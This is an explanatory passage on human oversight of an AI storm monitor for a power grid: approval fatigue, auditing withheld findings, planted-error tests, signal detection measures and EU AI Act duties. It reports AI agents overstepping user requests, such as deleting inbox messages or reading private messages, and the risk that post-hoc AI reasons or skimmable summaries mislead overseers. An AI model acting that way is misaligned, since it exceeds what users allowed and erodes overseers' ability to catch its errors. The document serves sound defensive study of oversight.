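The first two entries show how an operator can use the log to catch a mistake. An operator who sees that line 6 carries no current knows that the first reason is false. The second reason is true until 21:15, when a prompt suggests rerouting through Marsh and the link may be needed to operate the breaker.

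The fourth reason no longer applies once the briefed operator goes home, so at every handover the monitor should check again whether to show each finding it withheld for that reason. The incoming operator should also see the open decisions with their deadlines, and any equipment that earlier decisions have left close to its limit, such as line 2.

The monitor has to record the rule and score it uses at the time it uses them. If an AI system composes a reason later, when someone asks, that reason may be plausible but not the actual cause.

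### Checking a sample of the log

The operator can't read 390 entries an hour, so the log protects her only if someone else checks it. At the strict setting, the monitor withholds about 3,900 findings in a ten-hour storm, of which 16 are critical. An engineer who checks a simple random sample has these chances of finding at least one of the 16:

| Findings checked | Chance of finding a critical one |
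|---|---|
| **100** | 34% |
| **300** | 72% |
| **670** | 95% |

Doing 300 checks takes five hours at a minute each. If the engineer finds nothing wrong, the monitor could still have withheld as many as 37 critical findings, at 95% confidence. Finding nothing wrong in only 20 checks would be very weak evidence that the monitor isn't withholding critical findings.

A simple random sample of 300 withheld findings would catch only one or two of the 16 critical ones on average. The engineer can do better by checking some groups more heavily. About 165 of the withheld findings would have triggered an alert at the sensitive setting, and checking all of them finds eight of the critical ones. The remaining 135 checks, spread across the other 3,700 or so findings, have about a one in four chance of catching at least one of the other eight.

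Those 135 random checks are still essential, because the first group depends on the monitor's own scores. A confident error, such as classing line 6 as restored, gets a score far below the threshold. One critical finding among the 135 suggests about 28 in the rest of the log, although an estimate from a single case is very rough. After such a finding, the engineer should search for every other finding that the monitor withheld under the same rule.

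A utility could set the check up like this:

1. After each storm, an engineer who was not on shift checks everything just below the threshold, everything that matched nothing on the list, and a random sample of the rest. In quiet weeks, a smaller sample is enough to notice a change.
2. The engineer first sees the finding and the readings from that moment, without the monitor's reason, and judges whether it needed a prompt. The reason then appears.
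3. The engineer compares the judgement with what happened next, using repair crews' reports and customers' calls, which don't depend on the monitor.
4. If the desk has a second person during the storm, that person checks a few random entries every hour. A review the next morning can improve the filter but can't save line 7.

### Signs that the filter hides too much

Operators complain when a filter hides too little, but when it hides too much, the control room stays calm and the effects appear elsewhere. Apart from critical findings in the sample, the clearest sign that a filter is hiding too much is the share of incidents that operators first learn about from a phone call or a power cut, even though the log already contained a relevant finding. If that happened in four of the last 20 incidents, the filter failed four times, even if its average accuracy is high.

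Late prompts are another sign. If a finding spent six minutes in the log and became a prompt with one minute left, the prompt was correct, but most of the decision window had passed. Designers can measure the delay between each finding and its prompt.

Operators may also turn withheld findings into decisions themselves, and the log should have a button for this. Each use of the button identifies a rule that may need changing. If operators use it less, the filter may have improved or they may have stopped looking. If findings rise from 40 an hour to 400 while prompts stay at ten, someone should find out whether the extra findings were duplicates or the monitor is limiting how many prompts it sends.

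### Operators who open everything

Evidence that an operator can open with one touch doesn't burden them until they open it. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Some received a fixed piece of information about the forecast's uncertainty, some received none, and some could request as many pieces as they liked. This last group made the worst decisions. Most of them asked for several pieces, though many asked for fewer kinds as they learned which were useful.

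Extra time spent on one decision delays the next. At the strict setting, a new prompt waits about half a minute on average. If the operator opens every layer each time and this adds 90 seconds, the average wait rises to more than two and a half minutes. The prompt she studied thoroughly may turn out well, but a third of the seven minutes for the next one will have passed before she sees it.

The screen can record which layers the operator opens, for how long, and how much of the decision window was left when she answered. If operators open the same panel for almost every prompt of one kind, the prompt should include the figure they keep looking up, such as the load at Marsh. If they open every panel for every prompt, they may distrust the monitor or may never have learned which evidence matters. To find out which, a trainer can replay the scenario in the simulator, stop it, and ask the operator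 what she was looking for. If she names a specific doubt, she is checking the monitor, and the designer should make that check quicker. If she can't, she needs practice with the layers before the next storm.

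## Preventing routine approval

After two hundred prompts with sound advice, an operator reads the first few words of the next one, presses "reroute" and returns to her other work. This habit saves time, and nobody worries about it until something goes wrong. When the prompts ask for permission to act, the habit is called *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests without reading them after many that were harmless. Better wording won't prevent it, because operators stop reading even good prompts when reading has almost never changed their answer.

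### Divided attention and rare errors

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, describes complacency as a way of dividing attention rather than a fault of character. An operator with several jobs gives most of her attention to the ones that go wrong without it. She gives little to an automated monitor that rarely errs, and slightly less each time nothing bad follows. If this account is right, complacency should appear when people are busy and fade when they have only the machine to watch.

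An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) fits that prediction. Participants used a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and missed some of the faults. The system caught a constant share of faults for some participants and switched between a high and a low share every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant system noticed 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those with the variable system. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they noticed most of the missed faults with either system.

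The harm arose when the automation performed consistently for a long time and operators had other work to do. Both conditions are present at a storm desk after a quiet autumn. Parasuraman and Manzey add that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. If those rates applied to the storm monitor, reducing the share of its advice that is wrong from 10% to 1% would nearly double the chance that the operator misses any given error. The reduction would still be worthwhile, because she would miss 0.3 errors per hundred pieces of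 advice instead of 1.6.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) point out that a missed error doesn't prove complacency. Even an operator who divides her attention perfectly will miss things, because she can't look everywhere at once. She is complacent only if she checks less than the errors justify. Suppose one line in a thousand marked "restored" is really out, and each such mistake adds 50 minutes to the operator's work. Checking each line is then worth about three seconds. An operator who spends less than that is complacent, while one who spends a minute is checking too much.

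### Losing the skill to take over

After noticing an error, the operator has to do what the machine could not. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching a machine when little happens, and taking over requires skills they no longer practise. Automation also tends to fail in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than she did when she ran everything by hand. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it manually, but their successors would not have. She based her argument on industrial experience and other people's research, not on an experiment of her own.

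Later studies suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A grid operator who has let the monitor plan reroutes for two winters might similarly remember how to open a breaker but not which lines can carry the load.

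Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out precancerous growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, but it is unusual in measuring unaided performance.

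### What approval rates measure

Programmers who use AI agents probably answer more permission requests today than anyone else. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running commands or sending messages. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

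In August 2026, Anthropic announced that most new sessions on its individual and team plans would instead start in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data on how people handle manual prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how users change with experience. Both are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they count quite different things:

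| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| **97% approved** | Permission prompts to which users answered yes |
| **39% rejected** | Plans that Claude Code presented for approval |
| **About 20%, rising to over 40%** | Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with fewer than 50 sessions and those with 750 |
| **5%, rising to about 9%** | Turns that users interrupted, among those with around 10 sessions and more experienced users |
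| **13.6% caught** | Dangerous commands that paid testers refused in an experiment |

The 97% approval rate (an Anthropic post in March gave 93%) does not by itself show inattention. If three requests in a hundred are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses three at random and catches almost none of the bad ones. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject, which suggests the same people can be selective. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so part of the gap reflects what they are judging rather than how closely they read it.

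Experienced users auto-approve more often than beginners, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself classified these reasons. Experienced users may also differ from beginners because people who disliked the tool stopped using it, and users have more time to interrupt an agent that works unattended for longer.

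The experiment is much better evidence, because the researchers knew which request was bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

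The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work, let alone a grid operator. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Even so, only one in seven testers caught an obvious danger, which is hard to explain unless many prompts went unread.

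Combining the testers' reviews with auto mode would also have made almost no difference. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt told the user too little. For instance, some prompts showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Because the paper only covers cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often either practice ends badly, but the second group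 illustrates that careful reading doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the consequences.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes many steps, faster than its user can review them, and the user is also trying to get a job done, so the user relies on quick rules, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging it. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, which would teach agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

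Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence for the early steps than for the later ones. They cite research in which experienced developers used such quick rules with coding agents, along with decades of work on automation and studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking. Some of this evidence is only loosely related to oversight. For example, reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI is weak evidence of whether an engineer would notice a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as potential, and it remains a hypothesis.

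The argument also groups fatigue and boredom with loss of skill, which needs a different remedy. A tester who misses a command after 50 prompts may be tired or bored and could do better after a break, but a doctor who finds fewer growths after months of working with AI may have lost a skill, which a break won't restore. To show that overseeing agents causes skill loss, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and test what they catch.

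Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users lends the objection some support, though nobody has shown that those users interrupt at the right moments. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are part of the answer, but reply that tired people don't read explanations and logs either. The third is that well-aligned AI will need no overseer. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training it on the approvals of inattentive people could make matters worse.

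Anthropic's auto mode instead has software make the routine checks, on the grounds that it makes them better than people do. The evidence from the planted commands suggests that this is reasonable for routine programming. But it doesn't solve the problem Bainbridge raised. After blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval, and a person who has seen little of the work has to judge the cases that the software flagged as suspicious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and changes to a power grid certainly qualify.

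### Fewer requests and firmer limits

One remedy is to ask operators for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that asks five times with one that asks about everything. A reviewer who has approved three hundred harmless requests will probably approve a malicious one too, so the system that asks about everything can produce the worse outcome. These results come from a model, not from people. Attackers could also deliberately exhaust a reviewer with requests, a risk anticipated in Google DeepMind work described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

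*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no benefit from asking users to approve fewer actions. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

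| | Asked about everything | Model sorts | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Unrequested actions approved when the prompt appeared** | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| **Total time, including setting rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved most of the requests. The comparison of approval rates isn't quite fair to them, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even unasked.

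Eighteen prompts in a few minutes are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether fewer requests would help late in a long shift. It does show that removing harmless prompts doesn't automatically make people stricter about the rest. In the group with the sorting model, seven in ten prompts were for unrequested actions, and participants still approved nearly half of them.

Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility removes the prompts that least need a person's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Reading and searching need no check, nor do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can undo them. A classifier checks everything else. In a test on real Claude Code actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones but missed 17% of a set of 52 that had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected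 the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic admits that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who was already checking every action carefully.

A limit enforced by software is more dependable than a prompt or an instruction, as long as the software recognises the action. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. A mail program that required a password for deletions would have stopped it. But when Yan tested a classifier that sorted tools by what they could do, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have covered. On the grid, the breaker controls should therefore enforce the limit, so that it applies to the actual action and doesn't depend on an AI model's description of it.

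Batching, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, lets the operator see related actions together. The 39% rejection rate for plans may mean that people engage more with a whole plan than with single commands, though no experiment cited here tests this directly. With a batch, however, one press can approve a bad action along with nine good ones, so the screen should put any action that differs from the rest at the top and let the operator reject it separately.

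Some evidence supports varying the prompts, at least to counter habit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which people accepted consent dialogs more readily when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In a three-week field experiment with phone warnings, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2018) found that people kept heeding warnings better if their appearance changed. In a control room, however, changing the colour or layout also makes the deadline harder to find. It is safer to vary the content by opening each prompt with whatever is unusual about the request ("first time tonight that this line has been switched"), and to keep the colour and layout the same.

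Rotation and breaks address fatigue, but each change of operator brings in someone who doesn't know the state of the grid. Changing every half hour would mean 19 handovers in a ten-hour night, which would take over an hour and a half at five minutes each. Swapping two operators between approvals and other work at the same desk would probably take less time. Practice without the aid has some experimental support. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes mid-session caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. A utility could do the same on calm nights and use the simulator to practice for storms. The experiment didn't test whether occasional ten-minute sessions also preserve skill over years.

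Some remedies only add clicks. A simple test is whether the operator can complete the extra step without having read the request:

| Extra step | Can she complete it without reading? |
|---|---|
| **A second window asking "Are you sure?"** | Yes |
| **A box to tick, "I have read this request"** | Yes |
| **Typing the name of the line** | Mostly, by copying it from the prompt |
| **Choosing among options before the advice appears** | She can guess, but she has to look at the options |
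| **Entering a clearance number that the repair crew gives by phone** | No |

The fourth step is the cognitive forcing discussed earlier, which reduced overreliance in experiments. The last step takes the longest and is appropriate only for actions that could kill someone.

### 100 requests an hour

Suppose the utility lets the storm monitor act as an agent that asks the operator for permission 100 times an hour. The operator has 20 minutes an hour to review these requests, or 12 seconds each. Of the 100 requests, 80 are for reversible actions, 15 are for irreversible but minor ones, and 5 need a person to decide.

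| Requests | Example | What happens | Operator's time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80 reversible** | Move load between two transformers | The agent acts within fixed limits and logs it; she checks eight at random, at 30 seconds each | 4 minutes |
| **15 irreversible but minor** | Text 40 customers an estimated repair time | She reviews them in three batches of five, at two minutes a batch | 6 minutes |
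| **5 that need a person** | Switch on a line where a crew may be working | Each gets its own prompt, at two minutes each | 10 minutes |

The total is still 20 minutes, but each of the five serious requests now gets two minutes instead of 12 seconds. If a minor request can't wait for its batch, the prompt should appear earlier. The system should not treat the lack of an answer from her as approval for any of the five.

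An action should count as reversible only if someone will notice a mistake while it can still be undone. Each of the three moves that took line 2 from 80% to 98% of its rating could be undone, but together they left the line one fault away from an overload. A limit on total load would interrupt this sequence. If the agent may not load any line above 90% by itself, it can make the first move, to 86%, but must request approval for the second, to 92%.

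Sorting will sometimes put a serious request in the wrong group. Suppose one of the five serious requests each hour is wrong, or ten in a ten-hour night, and the sorter misfiles a tenth of them, so nine reach the operator. The rates from the Claude Code testers, 17% over the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, give a rough estimate of how many she would catch. Without sorting, she gets 100 requests an hour, passes 50 prompts in half an hour, and catches about 0.6 of the ten wrong requests all night. With sorting, she gets eight prompts an hour (five single requests and three batches), doesn't reach 50 for more than six hours, and catches about 1.1.

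Sorting nearly doubles the number of wrong requests the operator catches, even with the misfiled one, but around nine of the ten still get through. A trained operator with two minutes for each prompt should do far better than paid testers clicking through commands, but the utility shouldn't assume so. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore not enough for the worst cases. If four of the ten wrong requests would switch on a line while a crew is working on it, a breaker that won't close without the crew's clearance number stops all four, regardless of how they were sorted or how tired the operator is.

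The groups will need adjusting, but a run of approvals is not enough reason for the software to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against inferring a preference from repeated approval, which may reflect fatigue or hurry instead. If an operator has approved 200 requests of one kind in a row, the record would look the same whether she had read all of them or none. Before moving that kind of request into the automatic group, the utility should check what happened after those 200 actions and use planted errors to find out whether she was reading the requests.

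## Testing whether the operator can catch the AI's errors

Suppose the monitor makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. An attentive operator rejects 26 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones, so she approves 96.4% overall. A colleague who reads nothing and rejects 36 at random has the same approval rate but catches only 1.4 of the 40 errors on average.

| Operator | Errors caught, of 40 | Correct advice rejected, of 960 | Approval rate |
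|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 40 | 0 | 96.0% |
| **Attentive** | 26 | 10 | 96.4% |
| **Rejects at random** | 1.4 | 34.6 | 96.4% |
| **Approves everything** | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A manager who sees only the last column can't tell the second operator from the third. To measure oversight, the utility has to know which recommendations were wrong and count rejections of those separately from rejections of correct ones.

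### Sensitivity and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the task of catching an AI's errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is an AI error. A hit occurs when the operator rejects a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm occurs when she rejects a correct one.

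The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves her with some degree of suspicion. Wrong ones arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she has to set a threshold and reject whatever exceeds it. *Sensitivity* is how well her suspicion separates wrong advice from right. *Response bias* is her general readiness to reject, which depends on where she sets the threshold. The usual measures are:

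sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The attentive operator has a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 1.04%, which gives a d′ of 2.70 and a c of 0.96. The positive c means she needs a lot of evidence before she rejects anything. Her colleague who rejects at random has a d′ of zero.

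Suppose that with a new interface she catches 32 of the 40 errors but also rejects 30 correct recommendations. Her d′ is still 2.70, but c has fallen to 0.51. On this reading, the interface has made her more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The utility might still want the change if six missed errors do more harm than 20 needless rejections.

That reading could be wrong, because d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much for wrong advice as for right advice. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) found that this assumption fails for airport security officers. In the study, 31 officers inspected X-ray images first as they would at work, and then under an instruction to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who became stricter, hits on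 familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would suggest that they had become worse at the job, but eye tracking showed that they looked at the weapons just as often.

A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to spot than others, so the evidence varies more when a weapon is present. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a version of the measure that allows for this:

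dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, s is the spread of the evidence when no weapon is present divided by the spread when one is, and the suggested value for X-ray images is 0.5. With that value, the storm operator scores 1.95 on the old interface and 2.24 on the new one, which now looks like a real improvement. Nobody knows the right value for a control room, though the monitor's errors surely vary in difficulty too. A test report should give both measures and the raw counts, and treat a disagreement between the two measures as an open question.

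### Same accuracy, different mistakes

An interface can change people's bias without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those without help (their response criterion, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower). People who only explored the evidence showed no significant difference in bias from the unaided group, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got a recommendation alone.

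Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but the unaided participants were already very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which kind of mistake is worse. They also report that experts were just as susceptible, but their participants were members of the public with varying relevant knowledge, not professionals. A hit in their experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so a utility can't compare its own figures with theirs.

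The best bias toward accepting advice also depends on how accurate the AI is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and may switch. The final decision is right if both were right, if the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or if the person was wrong and accepted correct advice. Suppose an operator alone is right 85% of the time and the AI monitor alone is right 96% of the time, with independent mistakes. If she accepts 70% of the correct advice that contradicts her and 10% of the wrong advice, she is right 94.7% of the time, which is worse than the monitor alone. An operator with the same sensitivity but a stronger bias toward accepting advice, who accepts 95% of the correct advice that contradicts her and 44% of the wrong advice, is right 97.2% of the time.

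A utility that measured only overreliance would rate the second operator more than four times worse than the first. She is probably worse for decisions that could put a repair crew on a live line, but better for routine switching. The utility should therefore not set a target for how often operators reject the AI's recommendations, because they could meet it without getting better at spotting mistakes.

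### Running the test

The utility can compare the old dashboard with the new prompts in a simulator, using the operators who will work with them:

1. Engineers write storm scenarios and agree in advance, for each decision, which actions are right and when the decision window closes.
2. In most scenarios the monitor is right. In some it is wrong, for example because it relies on an old reading from Marsh substation. In others it is silent about a real problem, for example because it has classed line 6 as restored.
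3. Each operator works with both interfaces, at normal load (one switching job under way) and at peak load (three). Half of them start with the old interface, so that practice doesn't favour either.
4. Each scenario appears with the old interface for some operators and with the new one for others, so that neither gets the easier errors.
5. Nobody tells the operators which scenarios contain errors, or how many there are.

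The silent scenarios are essential when one of the interfaces filters findings. If the test includes only wrong recommendations, a design that hides too much can still get an excellent score.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Errors caught** | Share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects or corrects while a right action would still work |
| **Correct actions blocked** | Share of correct recommendations that she rejects, or approves too late |
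| **Unreported problems found** | Share of the problems the monitor missed that she notices in time to act |
| **Time left at the decision** | Deadline minus the moment she answers, negative if she is late |
| **Situation awareness** | Share of questions she answers correctly when the simulator freezes |
| **Workload** | Her rating of how demanding the session was |

The average time left can hide late answers. If one operator answers with six minutes to spare and another answers two minutes late, the average is two minutes to spare. The report should also give the share of late answers.

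To measure situation awareness, the trainer freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks a few questions. "Which lines are out of service?" tests whether the operator knows what is happening. "Which line could not take any more load?" tests whether she understands what it means, and "Which decision is due next?" tests whether she can look ahead. The trainer then compares her answers with the simulator's record. The best-known version of this method is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Operators' own ratings of their awareness cannot replace this test, as the helicopter experiment illustrated. Each freeze interrupts the work, so the trainer should measure response times in separate scenarios without freezes.

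In the NASA Task Load Index, the most common workload questionnaire, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low workload rating is a good sign only if the operator also catches the AI's errors. If she misses them, the work may have felt easy because she had stopped checking the AI's output.

After each missed error, the tester should find out where the oversight failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether a cue was accessible and timely and whether the overseer detected it. If the operator needed three touches to reach the age of the Marsh reading, the designer needs to move it. If the age was in the prompt, the tester should ask the operator whether she overlooked it or saw it and approved anyway, since the remedies differ.

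To measure how much bad advice misleads operators, the test can give some of them the same scenario without advice. In the life-support experiment, unaided students did 36 points better on the crucial fault than those whose aid misdiagnosed it. Comparing the two groups measures the problem far better than asking people whether they know that machines make mistakes.

### How many errors the test needs

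An operator who catches 26 of 40 errors has a measured catch rate of 65%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 50% to 78%.

Comparing two designs is hard when the test includes few errors. If operators catch 26 of 40 errors with the old interface and 32 of 40 with the new one, the improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 34 points better. The test would not show whether the new design is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 65% to 80%, the utility needs about 140 errors with each design.

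For instance, 24 operators could each work four two-hour sessions, one for each combination of interface and load. With 20 recommendations per session, three of them wrong, the test would include 144 errors per interface and take 192 operator-hours. Only 72 of those errors would occur at peak load, so the test could reliably detect a difference that appears only at peak if it were about 20 percentage points or more. That estimate treats every error as independent, but a careless operator will miss several, so the analysis has to compare each person's results on one interface with their own results on the other.

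In this test 15% of the recommendations are wrong, compared with 4% in the example at the start. A test with 4% errors would take 720 operator-hours at the same pace. But people find errors more easily when errors are common, so the shorter test will probably overstate how many errors operators catch in real work. The comparison between the two designs should be less affected, if both are tested with the same share of errors.

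### False guns in real luggage

Airport security officers face an extreme form of the same problem, since almost no bag contains a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, officers then see weapons more often, which should make weapons easier to find. They also learn whether they spotted each one, feedback that real threats almost never provide. The method also measures performance on the job. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

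The false images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of them. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon was badly placed (passing through the heel of a shoe, for example) or because no terrorist would hide it there (a gun lying on top of a small purse). They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

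Officers at this airport caught 88% of the false weapons. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so that figure likely overstates how many real weapons they would find. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Some officers might also learn to look for signs of a false image instead of a weapon. But officers who do well on false images also do better in a certification test, so the scores are more useful for comparing officers than for estimating how many real weapons they would miss.

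Putting more of the weapons inside bags would make the images more realistic, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against putting all of them there, because officers might then stop paying attention to the trays. Similarly, if a control room planted errors only in advice about transformers, operators would learn to check that advice and might neglect the rest.

### Planting errors in a control room

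A planted error is riskier on a grid than at an airport. The false gun disappears when the officer responds, and the officer can then inspect the real bag. An operator who believes a false recommendation about line 7 might open a breaker or send a crew out into the storm. The utility needs several safeguards:

- **No effect on the grid.** The breaker controls ignore any approval of a planted recommendation, and the screen reveals the test as soon as the operator answers.
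- **Errors she can catch at her desk.** The evidence is on the screen, so she doesn't need to phone another substation or send anyone to look.
- **No competition with real decisions.** The system plants errors only in quiet periods and withdraws them if a real prompt arrives. The simulator tests performance in storms.
- **Advance notice.** Operators know that the utility plants errors, but not when. They must treat every prompt as real, because the worst side effect would be an operator who ignores a genuine fault in the belief that it is a test.
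- **A check on realism.** An engineer who doesn't know which is which tries to sort planted errors from real ones. If the engineer can do it, operators will learn to as well.
- **No punishment for a few misses.** An operator who catches 65% of errors will miss three in a row about 4% of the time by chance alone.

Even with these safeguards, the utility can't deliberately withhold a warning in a live test, because hiding a real fault from the operator would be dangerous. Live tests therefore measure how well she checks the advice she gets, and the utility can only use the simulator to test whether she notices faults the monitor fails to report.

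### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the people who carry it out must be able to do five things. Each can be a line on a checklist or something to measure:

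| The overseer must be able to | What a checklist could record | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions** | The operator has had training | Share of malfunctions she notices |
| **Remain aware of automation bias** | Someone has told her about it | Drop in accuracy when the advice is wrong |
| **Interpret the output correctly** | She has a manual | Whether she can explain what "80%" refers to |
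| **Disregard or override the output** | The screen has a reject button | Share of wrong advice she overrides in time |
| **Stop the system safely** | There is a stop button | Time from the fault to a safe state |

The article does not prescribe a test or set a pass mark for any of these. It requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, but not that they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to give notice. Such a notice did not protect many of the students in the life-support study from relying too much on the output.

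Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to distrust the output, and that overseers who reject too much good advice lose the benefit of having the AI. They add that rejecting too much may still fit the law's purpose of reducing risk better than rejecting too little. A test that counts how many correct actions operators block would at least show how much of the AI's benefit is lost to the extra caution.

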